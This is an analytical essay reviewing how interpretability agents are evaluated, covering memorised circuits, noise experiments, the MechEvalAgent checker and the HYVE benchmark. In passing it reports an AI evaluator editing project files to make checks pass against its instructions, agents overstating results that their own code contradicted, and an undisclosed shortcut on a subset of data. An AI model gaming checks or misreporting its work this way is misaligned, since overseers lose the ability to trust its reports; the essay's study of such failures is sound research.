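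The published groups for this task also overlap. Head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups and head 12.23 to two. The agent is told to sort components into groups, but not whether a component can belong to more than one. If it puts each component in only one group, which is the natural reading, it can't reproduce the published answer exactly.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that different circuits can preserve the same behaviour, so the components researchers report depend partly on their pruning threshold and on what they count as part of the circuit. A published circuit can therefore be a good explanation without being the only correct one.

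### What a final answer leaves out

The scores compare only the final explanation with the published one. Claude gets no credit for testing whether head 9.9 responds to companies, because Wang and colleagues reported nothing on this. And if Claude ignored its results but still wrote the right description, it would score as well as if it had worked carefully.

Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise hypotheses a key advantage over the one-shot system, but they acknowledge that their evaluation cannot reward it. The examples they print support the claim that the agent designs sensible experiments but don't establish that these experiments make its explanations more accurate, which a comparison with the one-shot system should have shown.

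### Recall of the published circuit

A more serious problem is that Claude could already produce one of the answers from memory. Haklay and colleagues prompted it to describe the indirect-object circuit without tools or web access. In the reply they print, Claude puts 16 of the 18 heads in the correct group. It omits the two negative name movers and wrongly adds two heads to the duplicate-token group.

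GPT-5 also remembered parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It named two of the three main name movers and one of the four S-inhibition heads, and credited the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues. A judge that knows the circuit may also accept a vague description because it fills in the missing details from memory.

The agent's output gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terminology. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9, which used the term "name mover". The explanations also contained errors, although Claude could list most of the circuit when asked directly. Someone who read only the explanations could easily have thought they were based on the experiments alone.

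Renumbering the heads would be a simple way to detect recall. The heads within a layer can be reordered without changing what the model computes, so head 9.9 could become 9.2. If Claude then described the new 9.9 as a name mover, it would be repeating the paper. But Claude could still recognise the task and remember what kinds of heads to expect.

### Informed guessing

For entity tracking, Claude said every time that it didn't recognise the circuit. It still described a plausible mechanism in which early heads connect each object with its box, middle heads store the connection, and late heads find the right box and copy its object. This broadly agrees with the published account. But Claude couldn't name the heads, and it suggested layers 0 to 11, which would suit a model as deep as GPT-2 small, while the published circuit in Llama-7B extends to layer 29.

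Such guesses are possible because there are only so many ways to solve a simple task. If the answer is a word from earlier in the prompt, something has to find that word and copy it. An agent can also guess the role of a single head from its layer. Consider this rule for the indirect-object circuit:

| Layer | Guess |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | duplicate token |
| 4 | previous token |
| 5 and 6 | induction |
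| 7 and 8 | S-inhibition |
| 9 and 10 | name mover |
| 11 | negative name mover |

The rule puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group, but nobody could have written it without already knowing the circuit. Still, an agent using only the general pattern that early heads usually detect repetition and late heads usually copy answers would group many of the heads correctly, and the agent's instructions give it the layer of every head it studies.

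The natural control is to have Claude write its explanations without running experiments and have the judge score them. The difference between that score and the agent's would show how much the experiments contributed. Anthropic used a similar control in 2026 to evaluate interpretability tools on a different task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of another model's behaviour and predicted whether a proposed change would alter that behaviour. With each of three tools, it could also query the other model's activations up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier tests. The task didn't involve explaining circuits, but the result shows that an agent can use a tool and give good answers without the tool having improved them.

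### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how far the systems relied on their experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. On the indirect-object task, each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

where the shuffled result contains the same numbers in random order. At α = 0 the evidence is intact, and at α = 1 it is meaningless. If Claude were simply repeating what it remembered, its accuracy should stay about the same at every level of noise.

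Accuracy fell substantially for both systems, but only when α was above 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance. It is unclear why they did so well with results that were more than half noise.

Suppose a head puts 80 per cent of its attention on "Mary" and 1 per cent on each of 20 other tokens. Shuffling moves the 80 per cent to a random token, such as "store". The tool then reports the following.

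| α | Attention on "Mary" | Attention on "store" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 64% |
| 1 | 1% | 80% |

At 0.6, the wrong token already looks more important on this one prompt. But if each result is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different token each time, while the recipient's name always gets about a third of the attention. A careful reader of ten such results could work out the pattern without knowing the circuit. A reader who remembered the circuit could also notice the weak signal on the name and take it as confirmation. Both would do well at 0.6 and badly at 1, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

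The drop at high noise is ambiguous too. Claude is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may follow them when they clearly contradict its memory but fall back on memory when they are merely unclear. The experiment shows that the results affect Claude's accuracy, but not how much memory contributed to the original scores. It would help to repeat the experiment on a circuit that Claude couldn't have read about. If accuracy then fell at much lower noise levels, memory probably helped Claude on the indirect-object task.

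### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged, so a good grouping would put interchangeable heads in the same group.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The distance between heads 1 and 2 is

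distance = ½ × (√JSD from swapping KQ + √JSD from swapping OV)

If swapping KQ gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping OV gives 0.16, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.3. The researchers computed this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task, and then used the distances to calculate the silhouette score of each grouping.

The table gives the scores for the published groups, for random groups of the same sizes as the systems' groups, and for the two systems.

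| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
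| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Greater-than is missing, probably because all its attention heads belong to one published group, which leaves no second group to compare them with.

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, so they find some real structure. On average, though, their scores are close to zero, and the published groups score higher in four of the five cases. The exception is coloured objects, where the published groups hardly do better than the systems'. The gap is widest for entity tracking, where the published groups are much more coherent by this measure than either system's, even though the value-fetcher label looks doubtful for many individual heads.

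The best runs for acronyms are less impressive than they look, because that circuit has only eight heads and the agent's scores on it had a standard deviation of 0.17. A score of 0.30 is therefore roughly what the best of several runs might reach by chance. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs when no expert answer exists.

### Agreement with experts, and what the measure can't check

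If the silhouette score is useful for choosing among runs, groupings that score higher should also agree better with the experts' published groups. Haklay and colleagues tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same items. Ignoring ties, we can convert this correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two groupings of a circuit also agrees better with the published groups.

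| Circuit | Rank correlation | Chance that both measures prefer the same grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 87% |
| Acronyms | 0.51 | 75% |
| Entity tracking | 0.38 | 69% |
| Coloured objects | 0.32 | 66% |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 52% |

For Pythia, the silhouette score is no better than chance at picking the grouping that agrees with the experts. This may be due more to the published groups than to the measure, since four of the seven groups contain a single head, and one of those heads is the doubtful 2.6. The strongest result comes from GPT-2 small, whose circuit Claude had memorised. The distances don't depend on what Claude remembers, so this is good evidence that the experts' groups reflect something in the model. But one strong result and three moderate ones aren't enough to justify replacing expert judgement with the measure.

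The formula also hides some important differences. Name movers and negative name movers attend to the same names but write opposite things, so swapping their KQ weights might change almost nothing, while swapping their OV weights might change a great deal. If the two square roots were 0.05 and 0.55, the distance would be 0.3, the same as for two heads that differ moderately in both respects. A harmonic mean of the two similarities, as in ADAG, might help.

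Heads can also be far apart or close together for reasons unrelated to their role. A head in layer 0 receives almost unprocessed tokens, while a head in layer 3 receives what earlier layers have added. They could do the same job and still fail when exchanged, because each is suited to input in a different form. Two heads that barely affect the output on these 40 prompts will look interchangeable whatever they do. The method, as tested, applies only to attention heads, so it can't evaluate the MLP neurons and transcoder features in most attribution graphs.

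Most importantly, the measure doesn't take the wording of the labels into account. If the agent swapped the labels "name movers" and "induction heads", the silhouette score would be the same. The score can support the claim that three heads belong together, but someone still has to find out what they do. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say that it doesn't address all the pitfalls they describe.

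### Judging the investigation instead of the answer

A month earlier, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had addressed one of those pitfalls in *The Story is Not the Science* by evaluating how a conclusion was reached. Chenhao Tan (2025) explained the motivation in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of their system, arguing that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

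The system, MechEvalAgent, is built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and works through a checklist with three parts:

- coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions
- reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session that hasn't seen the report gets the same results
- generalisability: whether the finding holds for at least one new model or new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task

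Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, including the indirect-object circuit. In ten more, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. One of three human experts, all co-authors, went through the same checklist for each project.

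Haklay and colleagues worry about cases like the indirect-object replication. The research agent reported that its replication "strongly supports" the expected circuit. According to its own code, the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. A judge who compared only the agent's conclusion with the published one could have given it full marks. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent remembered the published result.

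In another project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicts the claim. In a third project, the agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. The measure was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set, so the shortcut made the result look slightly worse, but readers couldn't have known that from the report.

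### How reliable the checker is

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human experts found, and 51 that they missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of checklist items. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average, and it failed far too many projects. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent took under half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for those by humans.

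Some of the 51 extra failures may be mistakes, because the system ran three times on each project and an item counted as failed if any run failed it. If a single run wrongly fails an item 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). Counting an item as failed only when at least two runs failed it raised agreement with the experts to 89.4 per cent, which suggests that some of the single-run failures were mistakes. The experts rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. The per-project averages in the paper's appendix add up to about 137 extra issues, so either the issues were counted differently there or one of the figures is wrong.

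Claude Code also sometimes avoided giving negative feedback. In some early runs, it edited the project's files to make an item pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and logged every change. It also tended to pass items on the grounds that the checklist was ambiguous.

The human experts listed twenty failures that the system missed, and spotting many of them required judgement about what a result means. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, the report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across the task, but an expert noticed that the figure came from translation alone.

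A checklist like this could give credit for work that Haklay and colleagues' scores don't measure, such as testing a hypothesis on new kinds of prompts and reporting when it fails. It might also provide a common standard, which the field still lacks according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But memorization remains a problem, because the replication step uses the same model as the original research in a new session, and the model may recall the published circuit both times. The system checks for signs that a replication used outside knowledge, but Claude left few such signs when it explained the indirect-object circuit.

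A careful investigation can also end in a wrong label. An agent could run every planned test on head 2.6, report the results honestly and still call it a previous-token head, because the head happened to attend to the previous token on every prompt the agent used. The label would pass the generalisability check if it held for a single new example, and such an example is easy to find because the head behaves this way on 42 per cent of texts.

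## An agent measured on circuits whose workings are known

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found that published circuit analyses are an unreliable standard for grading an agent, because the expert labels can be wrong and the agent may remember them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by testing an agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), on small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. They call the benchmark AgenticInterpBench.

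### Building a transformer with a known circuit

The transformers come from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). Each starts as a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. One three-step program computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3.

1. For each token, record 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise.
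2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the recorded values over the selected positions.

A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer by calculating the weights instead of training them. An MLP layer carries out step 1, and an attention head in the next layer carries out steps 2 and 3. The compiled network follows the program exactly, but most of its weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained networks. Compiled networks also often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). An interpretability method could therefore do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained one.

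Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new network to have the same circuit. It has up to four attention heads per layer, so some heads have no part in the program. They assign each part of the program to a component in the same layer, choosing heads at random, and train the network to meet three requirements at once:

- It gives the right outputs.
- It responds correctly to swaps inside the circuit. The MLP's values on c, x, a stand for 0, 1, 0. If the researchers replace them with its values on x, x, a, which stand for 1, 1, 0, the output should become 1, 1, 2/3.
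- It doesn't respond to swaps outside the circuit. Replacing the value of any other component should leave the output at 0, 1/2, 1/3.

When the researchers left out the penalty for outside swaps, components that weren't supposed to matter affected the output. With the penalty, the 16 main networks passed every swap test on the validation data, and their weights looked much like those of ordinary networks.

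In one check, setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output, which Gupta and colleagues say may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". Replacing the same components with their average values did not change the output, and many researchers distrust zeroing anyway. The training also covers only the kind of inputs the program was written to handle.

### Eighty-four circuits and five roles

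Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks and left out the indirect-object task because an agent might remember it. They traced each component back to its part of the program, wrote a short note on its role, and gave it one of five tags.

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms each position separately, for example by doubling a number | MLP | 72 |
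| Combiner | merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | detects whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | summarises several positions, for example as a count | head | 32 |
| Router | copies content from one position to another | head | 11 |

That makes 163 components, or just under two per circuit on average. The largest circuit has ten.

In the running-fraction network, the MLP in layer 0 is an indicator and head 2 in layer 1 is an aggregator. According to their notes, the MLP registers whether each token is "x", and the head computes the fraction by attending over previous positions. The head was number 0 in the compiled version, so its number doesn't indicate its role.

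The agent gets the network, up to five examples of inputs and outputs, and the list of components in the circuit. It has to give each component a tag and a one-sentence description, then describe the task the whole circuit performs.

### How HYVE investigates a component

HYVE is a fixed sequence of instructions and tools that can run on different language models. It works through the components one at a time.

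1. Observe. The model plans what to measure, writes Python code to record activations or attention, runs it and summarises the results. It may not intervene at this stage.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes what the component computes, at which positions, and what this contributes to later components. It hasn't seen the five tags yet, so they can't restrict its ideas.
3. Validate. It designs an intervention, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. It should treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

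When a hypothesis is refuted, the model writes a new one, up to three in total. If none passes, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

Khan and colleagues present a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigates the running-fraction MLP. Claude found that the MLP's output for "x" was a distance of about 2.65 from its outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it patched the output for another letter into the position of an "x", then did the reverse. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, so the network behaved almost exactly as if the token had changed.

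The attention head attends equally to all positions so far. On c, x, a, this gives the correct running fraction, (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 1/3. One answer said that the head produces the running fraction and attends mainly to the "x" tokens, but that attention pattern would give a value close to 1. A validation plan for this head replaced its output with an average and checked whether the running fraction became less accurate. It would under either description, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake.

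### The account of connections gets no score

Once every component has a description, HYVE writes one or two sentences about how information flows between the components, and one or two about the task. The benchmark scores only the task description. If HYVE wrote that the MLP reads the head's output, when the head reads the MLP's, the error would not lower its score.

This gap is important because a circuit, unlike a list of components, includes the connections between them. The role descriptions cover these connections only partly, when they mention where a component gets its input. The benchmark already contains the information needed to score connections, since the programs determine which components feed which, and the annotation for the running-fraction head records that it uses the MLP's output. But a typical circuit has two components, so there would often be only one connection to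 get right.

### Two judges and the lower score

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the written answers. They mark each role description as wrong (0), partly correct (1) or correct (2), and each task description as right or wrong. The lower of the two marks counts. If GPT gives a role description 2 and Gemini gives it 1, the description scores 1, which becomes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it more harmful to credit a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one.

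The rule also stops either judge from raising a score on its own, which matters because both judges are among the models being tested. Each judge gave its own model a slightly higher task score than the other judge did. GPT's task accuracy was 0.73 when GPT judged it and 0.67 when Gemini did. Gemini's was 0.90 by its own judgment and 0.85 by GPT's. Both judges still ranked the four models in the same order.

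Two graduate students marked 68 role descriptions and 40 task descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.83 on roles and 0.96 on tasks. Agreement between the lower of the students' marks and the lower of the judges' marks was 0.76 on roles and 0.80 on tasks. The scores are therefore a fairly reliable measure of whether an answer matches the reference.

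### Results for four models

The table gives the results on all 84 circuits. Code success is the share of attempts to run code that finished without an error.

| Model | Tag accuracy | Role description | Task accuracy | Code success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | $34 |
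| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | own hardware |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 72 + 32 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent. HYVE doesn't know how common each tag is, so it couldn't have chosen this strategy deliberately. Even so, Qwen's 67 per cent is barely above that baseline, and Claude's 79 per cent is 15 points above it. Khan and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

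Task accuracy is weak evidence about the circuit, because the examples alone often reveal the task. A person who reads that the input c, x, a gives the output 0, 1/2, 1/3 can guess the rule without examining the network. HYVE's instructions even tell the model to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

The role descriptions are better evidence, but the agent could guess some of these too. Once it has worked out the task, it can think of a natural program for it and assign the program's steps to the components. The programs may be easy to guess because GPT-4 wrote most of them. Using programs instead of published circuits therefore prevents the agent from remembering an expert's answer, but not from making an informed guess.

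A stricter benchmark could include pairs of networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. One network might average the "x" indicator over the positions so far, while the other counts the "x" tokens and divides by the position number. An agent would have to examine the networks' internals to describe both correctly.

### Where the investigations fail

To find out which stage causes the trouble, Khan and colleagues examined ten tasks with 17 components by hand. One author rated how well each hypothesis followed from the model's own observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41, because it often added details it hadn't observed.

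The two students then rated whether each validation plan would test its hypothesis. GPT scored 1.71 out of 2, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. One weak plan was meant to test the hypothesis that an MLP detects spam by combining features from earlier tokens. The plan was to patch the MLP and remove one of its neurons, which was expected to worsen performance. That could show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines features. The students often disagreed about these ratings (a kappa of 0.37), so small differences between models mean little.

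GPT wrote the best plans, but its final descriptions were clearly worse than Claude's and Gemini's. Khan and colleagues attribute this to its code, which failed almost half the time. Common errors included using arrays of the wrong shape, misusing the software library, and not accounting for the start marker in the first position. GPT also left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did.

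Failed code can't be the whole explanation, because HYVE allows five attempts at each stage. If each attempt failed independently 48 per cent of the time, all five would fail only about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵). The true rate is probably higher, because a model is likely to repeat the same error. Code can also run without an error and still measure the wrong thing, which the success rate doesn't capture.

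### How much the experiments add

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE again without the observation stage, and then without validation, in which case the first hypothesis went straight into the final answer.

| Model | Role description: full | No observation | No validation | Task accuracy: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
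| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Removing validation barely lowered GPT's and Qwen's scores. On 84 tasks, a difference of 0.01 is about one task, and GPT's task accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.04 across three runs on a subset of 31 tasks. Claude's task accuracy fell by 10 points and Gemini's by 14, which is more than such variation would usually produce. Their scores on the role descriptions fell by only 6 or 7 points.

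Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct first guess needs validation, because only a causal test can justify accepting it. This is right in principle, but if tested descriptions are hardly more accurate than untested ones, a reader has little reason to trust a description more because HYVE has tested it. It would help to know how often the hypotheses that passed were correct, compared with those that never passed, but the paper doesn't report this.

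The researchers also gave the same materials to the coding agent Claude Code, without HYVE's fixed stages. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 tasks with 55 components. HYVE did better on tags and role descriptions, and its code ran successfully 94 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Code. Both had a task accuracy of 0.767.

Khan and colleagues read through the 31 Claude Code runs to see what the agent had done.

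| What Claude Code did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Made at least one causal intervention | 15 |
| Relied only on observation | 12 |
| Inferred the task from the examples without loading the network | 4 |

More than half the runs contained no causal test, and this didn't lower task accuracy. HYVE's main advantage here is that it forces the model to intervene. The result confirms that a correct task description is poor evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

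### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues then tried HYVE on a circuit that nobody had designed. Mamidanna and colleagues, who include one of HYVE's authors, had found in 2025 that a small part of Meta's Llama 3 8B is enough to complete prompts such as "12+30+7=". Their paper came out after the stated training cutoffs of the models under test, so those models are unlikely to have memorised it.

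The earlier paper didn't give the roles of individual components, so Khan and colleagues worked them out with interventions on 99 sums that Llama gets right. In the table, A, B and C are the three numbers, and head 16.21 is head 21 in layer 16.

| Component | Role | Llama's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | carries A to the last position | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | carries B | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | carries C | 75% |
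| Head 15.31 | backup for C | 98%, or 41% if 15.3 is also missing |
| Head 16.1 | further backup for C | 12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are also missing |
| MLP 20 | computes something that later layers use | 74% |
| MLPs 29 and 31, heads 26.3 and 28.18 | favour the answer but aren't needed | 99–100% |

The researchers included the last four components on purpose. Removing MLP 31 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. A careless reader of the logit lens would still conclude that this MLP produces the answer, because it puts the correct answer among its top five candidates for 57 per cent of the sums. But it promotes A, B, C and their pairwise sums almost as strongly as the answer.

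Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's run on head 16.1 shows the loop working as intended. Claude first hypothesised that the head was the main carrier of C, but removing it didn't change accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell sharply. Observation alone would have left Claude with the wrong answer, because the head attends mostly to C.

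Gemini often took a component to be a cause of the answer because its output correlated with the answer. HYVE's instructions may have encouraged this. According to the instructions as printed, all the listed components "have been identified as causally relevant to the task", which wasn't true of the four decoys. But Gemini got seven components wrong, so at least three of those do matter to the task.

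The results almost reverse the benchmark's ranking, in which Gemini wrote the best descriptions by a narrow margin. With half credit for partly correct answers, Gemini falls from 0.59 on the compiled programs to 0.20 on Llama, while Claude rises from 0.58 to 0.90 and GPT from 0.46 to 0.75. The raters and the rules differ, and ten components are too few to rank models. One plausible reason for Gemini's fall is that every listed component matters in the compiled circuits, so a model never loses marks there for assuming that a component matters.

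### How far compiled circuits resemble learned ones

Some trained networks seem to learn programs like the ones in the benchmark. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of Tracr by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs. They used interventions to cut these programs down to the parts that were needed. The method often recovered a simple program when the transformer also handled inputs longer than those it had trained on. But this evidence comes from small networks trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, not from models of ordinary text.

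Each network in InterpBench performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues warn that results on these networks may not carry over to larger models. They recommend using the benchmark to rule methods out, since a method that can't recover an accurate circuit in such simple networks shouldn't be trusted on a large one. Success is less informative because the training procedure gives each component a definite function and prevents components outside the circuit from influencing the output, so an agent never has to deal with decoys like those in the Llama test.

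HYVE also starts with a complete and correct circuit, which a researcher studying a new behaviour wouldn't have. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 InterpBench networks. Between 72 and 81 per cent of their errors were missed connections. If such a method missed the MLP in the running-fraction network, an agent would have to explain a head that averages a signal from an unknown source. *S^3martCirc* (2026) argues for a similar reason that researchers should find circuits and interpret their components together, so that each step can correct the other.

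### Later tests of interpretability agents

Nobody seems to have replicated HYVE independently yet, but Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) later tested related abilities in *Mechanist*. They had their research agent, also called Mechanist, Claude Code and another system reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged that Mechanist carried out the experiments more reliably. Mechanist also checks whether a supported conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model, which HYVE doesn't do. But the comparison again relies on published results, so it can't replace a test with a known mechanism.

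In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best score for telling texts with the concept from similar texts without it was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best steering score was only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. However, the agents could only measure activations during the search, so they couldn't test steering, and some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering. The low steering score therefore may not reflect the same difficulty with causal tests that HYVE had.

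Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can explain a circuit. The closest recent design, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), tests methods that find circuits. It uses InterpBench networks and natural circuits in GPT-2 small, with separate prompts for discovery, validation and the final test. Testing written explanations the same way would show whether agents that do well on compiled circuits also do well on natural ones, and would base the comparison on more than a single Llama circuit.
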